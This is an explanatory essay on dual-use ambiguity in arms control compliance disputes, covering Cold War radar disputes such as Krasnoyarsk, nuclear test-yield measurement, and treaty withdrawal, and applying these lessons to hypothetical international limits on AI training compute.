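# Dual-use ambiguity in arms control disputes and in future AI agreements

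## How permitted and forbidden activities come to look alike

Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of new AI models, and one of them runs a building full of AI chips. It tells the other that it uses the chips to answer customers' questions. The same chips could be training a forbidden model, and the other government cannot tell the difference from outside the building.

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for decades with other equipment. A large radar can track satellites or help direct missile defences, and a laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe may be working on a vaccine or a weapon. Such technology is dual use, meaning it has a permitted use, often civilian or defensive, and a forbidden or threatening one. Dual-use ambiguity arises when the available evidence fits both uses. This ambiguity depends on the rule as well as the object. If a treaty banned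 every radar above a certain size, the parties could argue only about a radar's size, not its purpose.

Political scientists compare dual-use technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's permitted use from its forbidden one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations, and so how much an inspection would expose. A state that cannot tell the uses apart from outside will want to send inspectors in, and the more integrated the technology is, the more the other state stands to lose by admitting them.

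No treaty limits AI computing today, so a dispute over the chips in that building is still hypothetical. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 25, 2026 and reached no binding agreement on AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the one concrete result was a plan to continue a dialogue and discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Two weeks before the meeting, Trump had rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons produced only an agreement to keep talking, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

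### Training, inference and compute

The kind of AI model that runs a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights, each of which is the strength of one connection between the model's processing units. Training is the process that sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as correction, in which the model makes a mistake and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Inference means running the model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights. The difference between training and inference is therefore whether certain numbers in the chips' memory are changing, and satellite photographs cannot show this.

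Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model generates outputs, called rollouts, and people or an automatic check (such as whether a computer program runs) score them. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, which makes this kind of training harder to distinguish from inference.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run models, measured in chips, hours of chip time or operations. Building and running models require almost all the same hardware. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines the graphics processing unit, or GPU, as a chip widely used both to train and to run AI models.

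A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers describe a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and a training run's size in total FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

To use round numbers for illustration, a cluster of 5,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and that achieve 40% of that speed in practice, would perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 1.7 × 10^23 a day. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The cluster would need about 580 days to reach that total, and twenty such clusters working together would need about 29 days.

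A limit on training compute would apply to the total amount used in training. An inspector would have to estimate that total from the number of chips, how long they ran and some account of what they were doing, because it can't be observed directly. An error in any of these inputs would carry through to the estimate.

### Three forms of ambiguity

*Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), a presidential report to Congress, contains an example of each form of dual-use ambiguity. It should be read as the accusing side's account. But it states the obligation and the finding separately for each charge, so a reader can see where the evidence stopped and judgment began.

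Ambiguity of purpose arises when the same object can serve two ends. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, confined American and Soviet missile defences to small areas. New radars for early warning of missile attack had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Large radars for tracking objects in space, or for checking that the other side was keeping its treaties, could stand anywhere. The Soviet Union said that a big new radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was for tracking objects in space. The US government judged that its main job was to detect and track missiles. According to the 1987 report, every radar of this type can track large numbers of objects accurately, so capability alone could not establish the radar's purpose. A rule that depends on what an activity is for is a purpose test. The building full of chips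 raises the same difficulty, since the chips are identical whichever account of their purpose is true.

A measurement is ambiguous when its margin of error extends to both sides of a treaty limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, a kiloton being the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT. Suppose one side estimates the other's test at 160 kilotons, with an error of 30% either way. The true yield could be anywhere from 112 to 208 kilotons, so the test could be either lawful or a violation. The two governments partly anticipated this problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This gave the testing state some leeway but did not improve the other side's estimates. In 1987 Reagan still called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" while American officials were reviewing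 their own methods of estimating yield.

A numerical limit spares the parties an argument about intentions. An AI limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would apply whatever the developer meant to do with the model. The parties would instead argue about estimates of the compute used, and an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with a wide margin of error would do little to show whether the developer had exceeded the limit.

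Ambiguity of combination arises when permitted parts add up to a forbidden whole. The ABM Treaty prohibited both a missile defence of the national territory and laying a base for one. The 1987 report called the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation, but it was much less certain about several other Soviet activities. It found ambiguous evidence on missile-defence components that crews could set up at new sites with little preparation, and an ambiguous situation on faster reloading of launchers. It found the evidence insufficient to assess compliance on whether Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had gained some ability to stop ballistic missiles. It judged the testing of anti-aircraft and missile-defence components together to be a probable violation. The report concluded that all these activities, taken together, suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a defence of its whole territory.

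This kind of argument is hard to dismiss, because a government that wanted a forbidden defence might well assemble it in such pieces, each with an innocent explanation. But the same argument lets an accuser build a grave charge out of individually weak findings, and the accused cannot refute it by explaining any single piece. In AI the pieces would be data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers could spread one large training run over many modest sites, for example of 5,000 chips each. They conclude that inspectors facing a well-resourced state may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. By the arithmetic above, one 5,000-chip cluster would stay below the mark for a year and a half, but twenty together would pass it in a month.

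A single object can raise more than one of these problems. The Krasnoyarsk radar raised a dispute about its own purpose, and it was also the largest item in the charge about combination.

### How a compliance dispute runs

Accusations under arms control treaties tend to go through similar stages, though governments skip some and repeat others. The dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went through nearly all of them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1987, and it banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

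States monitor each other mostly with their own satellites, seismometers and radars, known as national technical means. The ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately concealing things from it, but did not require either party to change its existing construction practices to make monitoring easier.

A state that sees suspicious activity asks the other government about it in private. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States first asked Russia about a suspect cruise missile in 2013 and first accused it publicly in 2014. Asking in private gives the other government room to explain or quietly stop, and lets the questioner decide how much to reveal about its sources.

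The accused state then explains its activity or denies the charge, as Russia did repeatedly. An innocent state can be in almost as awkward a position as a guilty one, because a convincing explanation may require showing the other side the object, the test data or the building.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, either party can take the matter to a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties discuss compliance, usually in private. The ABM Treaty required its Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no power to rule on them, and each side provided information voluntarily. The INF Treaty had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016 after the United States called a meeting that October. Both sides raised their concerns but made no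 progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A second meeting followed in December 2017.

A public finding may come before or after the commission meets. In the INF case it came in July 2014, more than two years before the meeting. Russia made its countercharge on July 28, asserting that American MK-41 launchers broke the treaty, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2019). A countercharge can be useful to the state that makes it even when it is true. Outsiders who lack the evidence now see two governments accusing each other, and a concession by either would look like an admission.

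The parties may then settle the dispute by removing the object or agreeing on a clearer rule, or they may leave it unsettled and keep the treaty. For example, in the 1987 report Reagan charged that Soviet underground tests had repeatedly let radioactive debris drift across the border, in breach of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and complained that Soviet officials refused to discuss it. He conceded in the same report that the debris posed no calculable risk to health and had no apparent military significance. Neither government left the treaty over the dispute.

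One party may also withdraw from the treaty. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that on December 4, 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and said Washington had raised the issue at least 30 times since 2013. Russia had 60 days to comply. American and Russian officials met in Geneva in January but did not agree. The United States gave notice on February 2, 2019, and its withdrawal took effect on August 2. The NTI timeline also records that Trump had announced the plan to withdraw on October 20, 2018, some six weeks before the 60 days began.

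### What a withdrawal clause requires

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw, under a clause whose wording has changed little since 1963. Under that year's test ban treaty, as reproduced in the British parliamentary record (Hansard 1963), a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice but need not give reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 kept this wording but also required the withdrawing party to notify the UN Security Council and state the events it has in mind (Nielsen and Simpson 2004). The ABM Treaty also required a statement of the events and lengthened the notice to six months.

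The departing state decides for itself whether its reasons meet this standard. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law journal note, cites the jurist Schwelb's view that each party interprets the clause itself but must do so in good faith. Good faith is hard to enforce. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993, suspended it, and revived it on January 10, 2003, which SIPRI describes as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. Its stated reasons in 1993 included a US-South Korean military exercise and the alleged partiality of international inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev raised two good objections, which had no practical effect. They asked how the exercise or the alleged partiality could have jeopardised the country's supreme interests, and they pointed out that the complaints in the 2003 letter, about President Bush's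 "axis of evil" and a feared American attack, did not appear in the 1993 notice on which North Korea was relying.

An unresolved charge of cheating makes the withdrawal clause much easier to use. The departing state must cite an extraordinary event connected with the treaty's subject, and a violation by the other party is the most natural candidate. A wish for new weapons or a change of strategy at home would be far harder to present as one. The departing state does not have to prove the charge before a tribunal, and dual-use ambiguity may leave the accused unable to disprove it.

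NIPP (2018), a US defence think tank, wrote that Russian violations of the INF Treaty gave Washington a strong case for invoking its supreme interests to withdraw, and that leaving was the best route to a new treaty with stronger verification or to other options. The White House statement on the withdrawal put the Russian missile first and later mentioned that China and Iran, which were never parties, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the ranges that the treaty banned. A second motive does not prove that the stated reason was a pretext. Russia may have broken the treaty, and the United States may also have wanted freedom to answer China. Evidence about a missile can show whether a charge is true, but not whether it is the real reason for leaving.

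A charge of cheating can also give a state a way to leave a treaty without using the withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, if one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In July 1988 American agencies recommended by three to two that Reagan declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988), would have set the stage for abandoning the ABM Treaty. A memorandum to Reagan in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* already calls the radar illegal, but reports that the president's advisers were split over how much of the treaty to risk over it.

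## Radars that could serve two purposes, 1972 to 1989

The ABM Treaty's drafters expected trouble over radars, and the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. In July 1970 American negotiators told the Soviet side that its existing early-warning radars could track warheads at great distances and so had "a significant ABM potential". That statement appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), a collection of the side documents that contain much of the treaty's detail on radars. Both governments wanted warning of an attack, so the negotiators could not ban such radars. Instead they wrote rules about a radar's location, power, testing and purpose. Over the next two decades the two governments quarrelled over all of these rules.

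### Why one radar can do several jobs

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. A traditional dish has to turn towards whatever it is tracking, so it can follow only one or two objects at a time. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with thousands of small transmitters. Its computers delay the signal slightly from one transmitter to the next, so that the waves reinforce one another in a chosen direction. Changing the delays moves the beam almost instantly. *Charges of Treaty Violations* (John Pike and Jonathan Rich, Federation of American Scientists, 1984) put the typical coverage at about 60 degrees either side of the direction the face points. Within that area the radar can track hundreds of objects at once, several thousand kilometres away.

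The objects a radar tracks may be satellites or warheads. Operators giving early warning need to know that missiles are coming and roughly where they will land. Operators directing a missile defence must also separate warheads from decoys and guide interceptors to them, which takes finer measurement and usually shorter radio waves. Soviet early-warning radars worked at wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres, while the radar that managed Moscow's missile defence worked at about a centimetre, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). A radar's design therefore gives some evidence of its purpose, but one radar can do several jobs, and governments build radars with that in mind. The United States described its radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, as serving treaty verification, space tracking and early warning, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign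 Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

The drafters worried about large radars in particular because such radars take years to build, while interceptors could be deployed much faster. A state that already had suitable radars across its interior, all supposedly for other purposes, could leave the treaty and have a national missile defence before the other side had time to respond.

### The rules of 1972

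Article VI of the treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, has two parts. Article VI(a) barred each side from testing ordinary missiles, launchers or radars "in an ABM mode" or giving them the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles (the long-range missiles the two countries aimed at each other). Article VI(b), the location rule described earlier, required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of national territory, facing outward.

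The location rule suited early warning. A radar of this type cannot detect objects below the horizon, so a state that wants the longest possible warning will put it near the edge of its territory anyway. A radar there that faces outward covers little of the country behind it, where interceptors would have to meet incoming warheads. The rule therefore did little to hinder a state that wanted only early warning, but it made the radar much less useful for secretly building a missile defense.

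Agreed Statement F added a limit on size. It banned phased-array radars above a certain "potential", which the negotiators defined as

potential = average emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

and capped at three million. Power determines how strongly the radar illuminates a target, and area determines how much of the echo it collects. For a radar that must search a given patch of sky in a given time, the range of detection grows with the fourth root of this product. Three million was also the figure that the two sides assigned to the smaller of the two large missile-defence radars that the treaty allowed at a missile-silo site. A radar above the cap was thus, by this measure, more powerful than a real missile-defence radar.

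But Statement F allowed larger radars at permitted missile-defence sites and test ranges, and for early warning if they met the location rule. It also exempted radars for space tracking and treaty monitoring, which could stand anywhere.

A radar that emits 100,000 watts on average from an antenna of 300 square metres has a potential of 30 million, ten times the cap, and can search out to about 1.8 times the range of a radar at the cap. Its owner can legally put it in the middle of the country to track satellites, but not to give warning of missiles.

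In practice the cap alone ruled out almost no radars. Podvig gives the transmitting antenna of the new Soviet early-warning radars as 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres, which reaches three million watt-square-metres at an average power of only 2,500 watts. Any radar important enough to dispute therefore exceeded the cap, and its legality depended on the exemptions.

### Testing "in an ABM mode"

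The ban on giving an air-defence radar missile-defence capabilities was hard to apply, because the treaty did not specify how much capability was too much. The ban on testing at least concerned events that the other side could sometimes observe. On April 7, 1972, the American delegation listed some events that it would count as testing. One was a radar taking measurements on a target that flew like a strategic missile, during the target's re-entry into the atmosphere. Another was a radar taking measurements in conjunction with a test of an interceptor or a missile-defence radar at the same test range. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, meaning the recording of a test flight. This exemption made the rule depend on a radar's purpose as well as on what the radar did. The Soviet side had not agreed to the list.

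In 1973 and 1974 American observers concluded that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, had probably tracked strategic missiles in flight. A State Department report that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed in 1979 called the activity ambiguous. The Soviet military could have been using the radar to record its missile tests precisely, or taking a first step towards upgrading the SA-5 to intercept missiles. An upgrade would have needed much more testing, of a different kind, and visible changes to other parts of the system, but neither had followed. Soviet officials denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit instrumentation. The activity stopped shortly after the United States raised the matter. American officials never established its purpose, though they had little need to once it had stopped.

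In November 1978 the two governments agreed on a secret definition of testing a radar in an ABM mode. As American officials later described it, a radar met the definition if it guided an interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile while a missile-defence radar was guiding an interceptor. Tracking alone did not count. The new text kept an exemption for radars built and used only as instrumentation, and the United States used this exemption to justify one of its own measuring radars at the Kwajalein test range in the Pacific.

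This rule was clearer but covered less. In 1985 the two sides extended it to the operation of air-defence radars while missiles were in flight. By 1988 the United States was objecting to other combinations, such as missile-defence radars running during the launch of anti-aircraft missiles. In 1990 the Bush administration still alleged a probable violation of the treaty, based on the American statement of 1972, but conceded that it knew of no violation of the definition both sides had signed.

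The treaty allowed missile-defence radars at existing test ranges, but the two governments had not agreed on which sites counted. In 1972 the American delegation had named one Soviet range, at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected this. When a new missile-defence radar appeared on the Kamchatka peninsula in 1975, it might have meant that the Soviet Union was illegally opening a new range. However, an older radar of the same general kind already stood there, which supported the Soviet reply that Kamchatka had always been a test range. The governments settled the question by agreeing that these two ranges were the only Soviet ones and clarifying how either side could add another.

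### Krasnoyarsk

American intelligence discovered the radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. It far exceeded the cap, so it was legal only if it was for space tracking, as the Soviets claimed. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions that Reagan approved for the treaty's 1988 review, sets out the American case against that claim.

Much of this case rested on features visible from a satellite. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. It resembled radars that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars, and it filled a large gap in Soviet warning coverage. Its face was tilted towards the horizon, where missiles first appear, rather than the sky above. Soviet negotiators replied that the beam would point in a different direction from the face, which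 is possible with a phased array. The Americans answered that the tilt still favoured the horizon. They conceded that the radar might track some satellites in medium to high orbits, but said it could do so only infrequently and that other Soviet radars were better placed.

Outside analysts reached quite different conclusions from the same features. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described the radar as a future "battle manager" for a national missile defence. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists had argued that it was badly placed for both early warning and missile defence, and would detect less than a tenth of the satellites in orbit. Pike and Rich concluded that its most plausible use was directing attacks on satellites over Soviet territory. In that case the Soviet explanation would have been more or less true, since the exemption for tracking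 objects in space did not depend on the reason for tracking them.

Historical evidence now suggests that the radar was built for early warning. Podvig found that the Soviet government approved it in September 1979 as part of a plan for its early-warning network, and hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar. He adds that it would certainly have been used for space surveillance too. The Soviet explanation was therefore misleading but not wholly false. This is a serious weakness in an exemption based on purpose, because nearly every large early-warning radar tracks satellites some of the time. Statement F did not specify whether tracking satellites had to be a radar's only purpose, its main purpose or one of several.

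Some Soviet officials knew the radar was a problem well before their government admitted it. In a note of December 24, 1986, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the interior. Soviet diplomats kept defending it for more than two years. In September 1987, Gorbachev let members of the US Congress and their experts visit. They found an unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast. These features made it an unlikely headquarters for a nuclear battle, but they did not justify its location.

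The Soviet government agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM treaty" (The Harvard Crimson, *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw*, 1989). He said Gorbachev's government had needed four years to determine that the radar's location broke the treaty. Katayev's note makes it hard to accept this as the full explanation for the delay.

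The location rule nearly settled the case, since nobody disputed the radar's distance from the border or the direction of its antenna. But the rule applied only to early-warning radars, so the United States still had to show that this was one, and the space-tracking exemption let the Soviet side argue its case for six years. The other radars of the same generation are better evidence for location rules. Eight of them stood on the Soviet periphery and faced outward, and they could track satellites and warheads just as well as the one at Krasnoyarsk could. American officials worried that these radars might one day support a national defence, but in 1990 the Bush administration accepted that they appeared consistent with the treaty.

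In 1984, Pike and Rich had proposed ways to remove most of the difficulty. One was to ban both sides from deploying any new phased-array radar that had a power-aperture product above three million watt-square metres and was of a type tested in an ABM mode, unless it was a permitted early-warning radar or stood at a permitted missile-defence site or test range. Neither side could then exempt such a radar from the location requirement on the grounds that it tracked satellites. They also suggested defining "periphery" and "outward" numerically.

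### Gomel

In 1987 the Soviet Union dismantled some missile-defence radars at Sary Shagan and moved parts of them to an electronics plant at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. The parts came from two types of radar that Western officials called Flat Twin, a large radar made in sections, and Pawn Shop, which fitted in a van-sized container. Soviet officials said the parts would be put to civilian use. The Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had begun deploying missile-defence radars at a forbidden site.

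American inspectors examined and photographed the equipment that December at Soviet invitation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to admit them. The inspection did not change the American position, because the dispute was no longer about what the equipment was doing. Under the 1978 agreement, a radar of a type tested in an ABM mode could not be deployed outside the permitted sites "to carry out any functions". This is a counting rule, which assigns an object to a treaty category by its visible features or test history, regardless of its use. Radars of the Flat Twin and Pawn Shop types had been tested in an ABM mode, so a civilian purpose was no defence.

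The remaining disagreement was over the word "deploy", which the treaty did not define. In its instructions, the State Department said that the Soviet side had begun deployment by building a pedestal for the Flat Twin, and that it did not matter that the equipment did not work. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, thought the charge was unfounded. He compared the Soviet action to sending an American radar from a test range back to its manufacturer and taking it apart there. His comparison seems persuasive for a pile of parts, but less so for a newly built pedestal.

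The two governments could settle the Gomel dispute without agreeing on whether there had been a violation. The Soviet Union kept denying one but offered in October 1988 to destroy the parts, and did so that winter. Destroying some surplus equipment meant giving up much less than abandoning a radar as large as the one at Krasnoyarsk, which probably helps to explain why Gomel took about a year to resolve.

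### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union also complained about American radars. The United States had built early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England before 1972, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased arrays. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze and the defence minister, signed a memorandum arguing that Article VI forbade such radars outside national territory. The memorandum, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, added that the new radars had characteristics similar to those of missile-defence radars.

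The dispute was mainly legal, since both governments knew where the radars were and that they were for early warning. The United States argued that Article VI(b) restricted deployments "in the future", so it did not apply to existing sites, and that nothing in the treaty prohibited modernising them. On this reading, the treaty protected the sites themselves and not just the equipment there in 1972. The United States also noted that the Soviet Union claimed the right to modernise its own early-warning network with phased arrays.

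The American reading is reasonable, but others are possible. A new phased array can do things that an old radar cannot, and the treaty placed special limits on large phased arrays. If replacing an old radar with a phased array did not count as "deploying" one, then a country with an old site had a good deal of freedom. The location rule left this question open because it did not specify what a country could do with a radar that was already in the wrong place.

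The countercharge was also useful in bargaining. The 1987 memorandum proposed that all three radars be mothballed and that both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, it suggested dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. The American delegation had orders to refuse any trade of Krasnoyarsk for Thule and Fylingdales, and the Soviet Union eventually gave up its radar without such a trade.

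Even the phrase "oriented outward" was open to some dispute. The PAVE PAWS early-warning radars in the continental United States stood near the country's edges but covered 240 degrees. A straight coastline leaves only 180 degrees of sea in front of a radar, so the other 60 must fall on land. The United States said the wide coverage let it use fewer sites. Pike and Rich, who had little sympathy for the Reagan administration's charges against Moscow, doubted that the two newest radars, in Georgia and Texas, fully met the rule.

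The Soviet side proposed classifying radars by their technical characteristics. The American delegation was instructed to reply that comparing only individual features, observed from a distance, would give "only ambiguous conclusions". It also had orders not to give out information on PAVE PAWS or compare it with a radar left over from the dismantled American missile defence. Each side could have learned more from a frank exchange of data than it did from satellites, but the United States did not need to offer one to press its charge or defend its own radars.

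### Globus II at Vardø

A later dispute concerned a radar that the location rule did not cover. In the late 1990s the United States and Norway moved a powerful American radar from California to Vardø, on Norway's Arctic coast, roughly 60 kilometres from Russia. Norwegian officials said the radar, Globus II, was for tracking satellites and space debris, but Russian officials thought it was for American missile defence.

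Agreed Statement F covered only phased arrays, so it did not apply to Globus II, which uses a steerable dish. Article VI(b) applied only if the radar was for early warning. The treaty also barred both sides from stationing missile-defence components abroad, but applying that ban required deciding whether Globus II was one. A radar precise enough to measure small debris can also gather detailed data on missiles and warheads in flight, and Vardø is well placed to observe Russian missile tests. Russia could therefore reasonably be suspicious even if Norway's description was accurate. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, and the two sides never agreed on whether Globus II was a missile-defence component.

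## Nuclear tests close to the permitted size, 1963 to 1990, and the later zero-yield dispute

Disputes over nuclear tests were about measurement, unlike the radar disputes, which were mostly about what an object was for. Governments argued over whether a tremor was an explosion and, if so, how large the explosion was.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitoring stations could usually detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

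*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The history of the bargaining supports this view. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, and by February 1963 it was again talking of two or three. The number of inspections wasn't the only obstacle. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the American negotiator's warning that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections.

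About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas where inspectors would find few military secrets. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, therefore proposed a separate inspection quota for the Kuriles. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole country, with no more than four in any one year, and another 10 for the Kuriles alone, with no more than three in any one year. The Soviet Union would have kept its average of three inspections a year for most of its territory, while the United States could have made seven in a single year.

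The governments chose a simpler solution, a treaty that needed no inspections because it still allowed underground tests, the kind that would have required them. Khrushchev signalled in July 1963 that he would accept such a ban. Talks with the Americans and the British opened in Moscow on July 15, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

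### From magnitude to yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited those underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a paper from Columbia University, divides monitoring such a limit into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. Detection and identification are easy at 150 kilotons, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious".

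Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, which they calculate from the size of the seismic waves that reach distant stations. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. The usual formula is:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b determines how quickly magnitude rises with yield. Both depend on the test site, and seismologists find them by comparing the magnitudes of past explosions with their known yields. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada but not those of tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

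*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives the constants a and b for both sites, taken from earlier seismological studies. The yield for a magnitude m is then Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

| Site | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons | 6.08 |

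The same magnitude therefore indicates a gross violation at one site and a test roughly at the limit at the other. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to a lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons. The difference arises because the upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy, so an explosion there looks smaller from a distance. Seismologists call this difference between sites magnitude bias.

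Even with the right constants, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. If the true magnitude of a Semipalatinsk test could be anywhere from 6.0 to 6.2, its yield could be from about 117 to 215 kilotons. If a state conducted every test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, and the errors fell evenly on both sides, about half of the estimates would be above the limit. A few high estimates were therefore weak evidence of cheating, and analysts had to look at the whole series of tests.

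### The charge of Soviet cheating

In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet yields for magnitude bias. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. According to the paper, the new assumptions made Soviet tests that had looked like 300 kilotons count as lawful, and within a year the Soviets were conducting tests whose corrected yields still appeared to be twice the limit.

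In March 1983 Reagan told a news conference that there was every reason to think the Soviet Union had broken the limit many times. His report to Congress the following January acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous but still called some tests likely violations, a finding he repeated in 1987. His administration would not seek ratification of the treaty until the Soviet Union accepted better verification, although both governments were observing the limit in the meantime.

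Many seismologists thought the finding was wrong. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes it to a failure to allow properly for the geological differences between the sites. Other researchers checked the yields with surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and so avoid much of the absorption deeper down. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet government was testing up to the limit and respecting it.

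The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, reached the same conclusion. Its *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that the yield estimates for Soviet tests fell within the range of error expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less.

The Heritage Foundation's complaint about the 1977 correction was reasonable, because American scientists had inferred the bias without a known Soviet yield to check against. But the bias was real, and ignoring it would have been a larger error than estimating it imperfectly. Van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in American monitoring procedures and then treating it as a fatal flaw in seismology itself.

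The treaty's protocol contained a partial remedy. It required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let each side calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the United States was withholding partly because it was unsure of Soviet yields.

### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site, using a technique called CORRTEX. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes CORRTEX as the alternative to remote seismology, which it considers too inaccurate for the purpose. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through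 the same rock.

This method doesn't depend on how seismic waves change on their way to a distant station. It can settle whether a declared test was 140 kilotons or 170. But it can't detect a secret test, because it works only if the testing state announces the test and lets foreign technicians set up equipment near a nuclear weapon.

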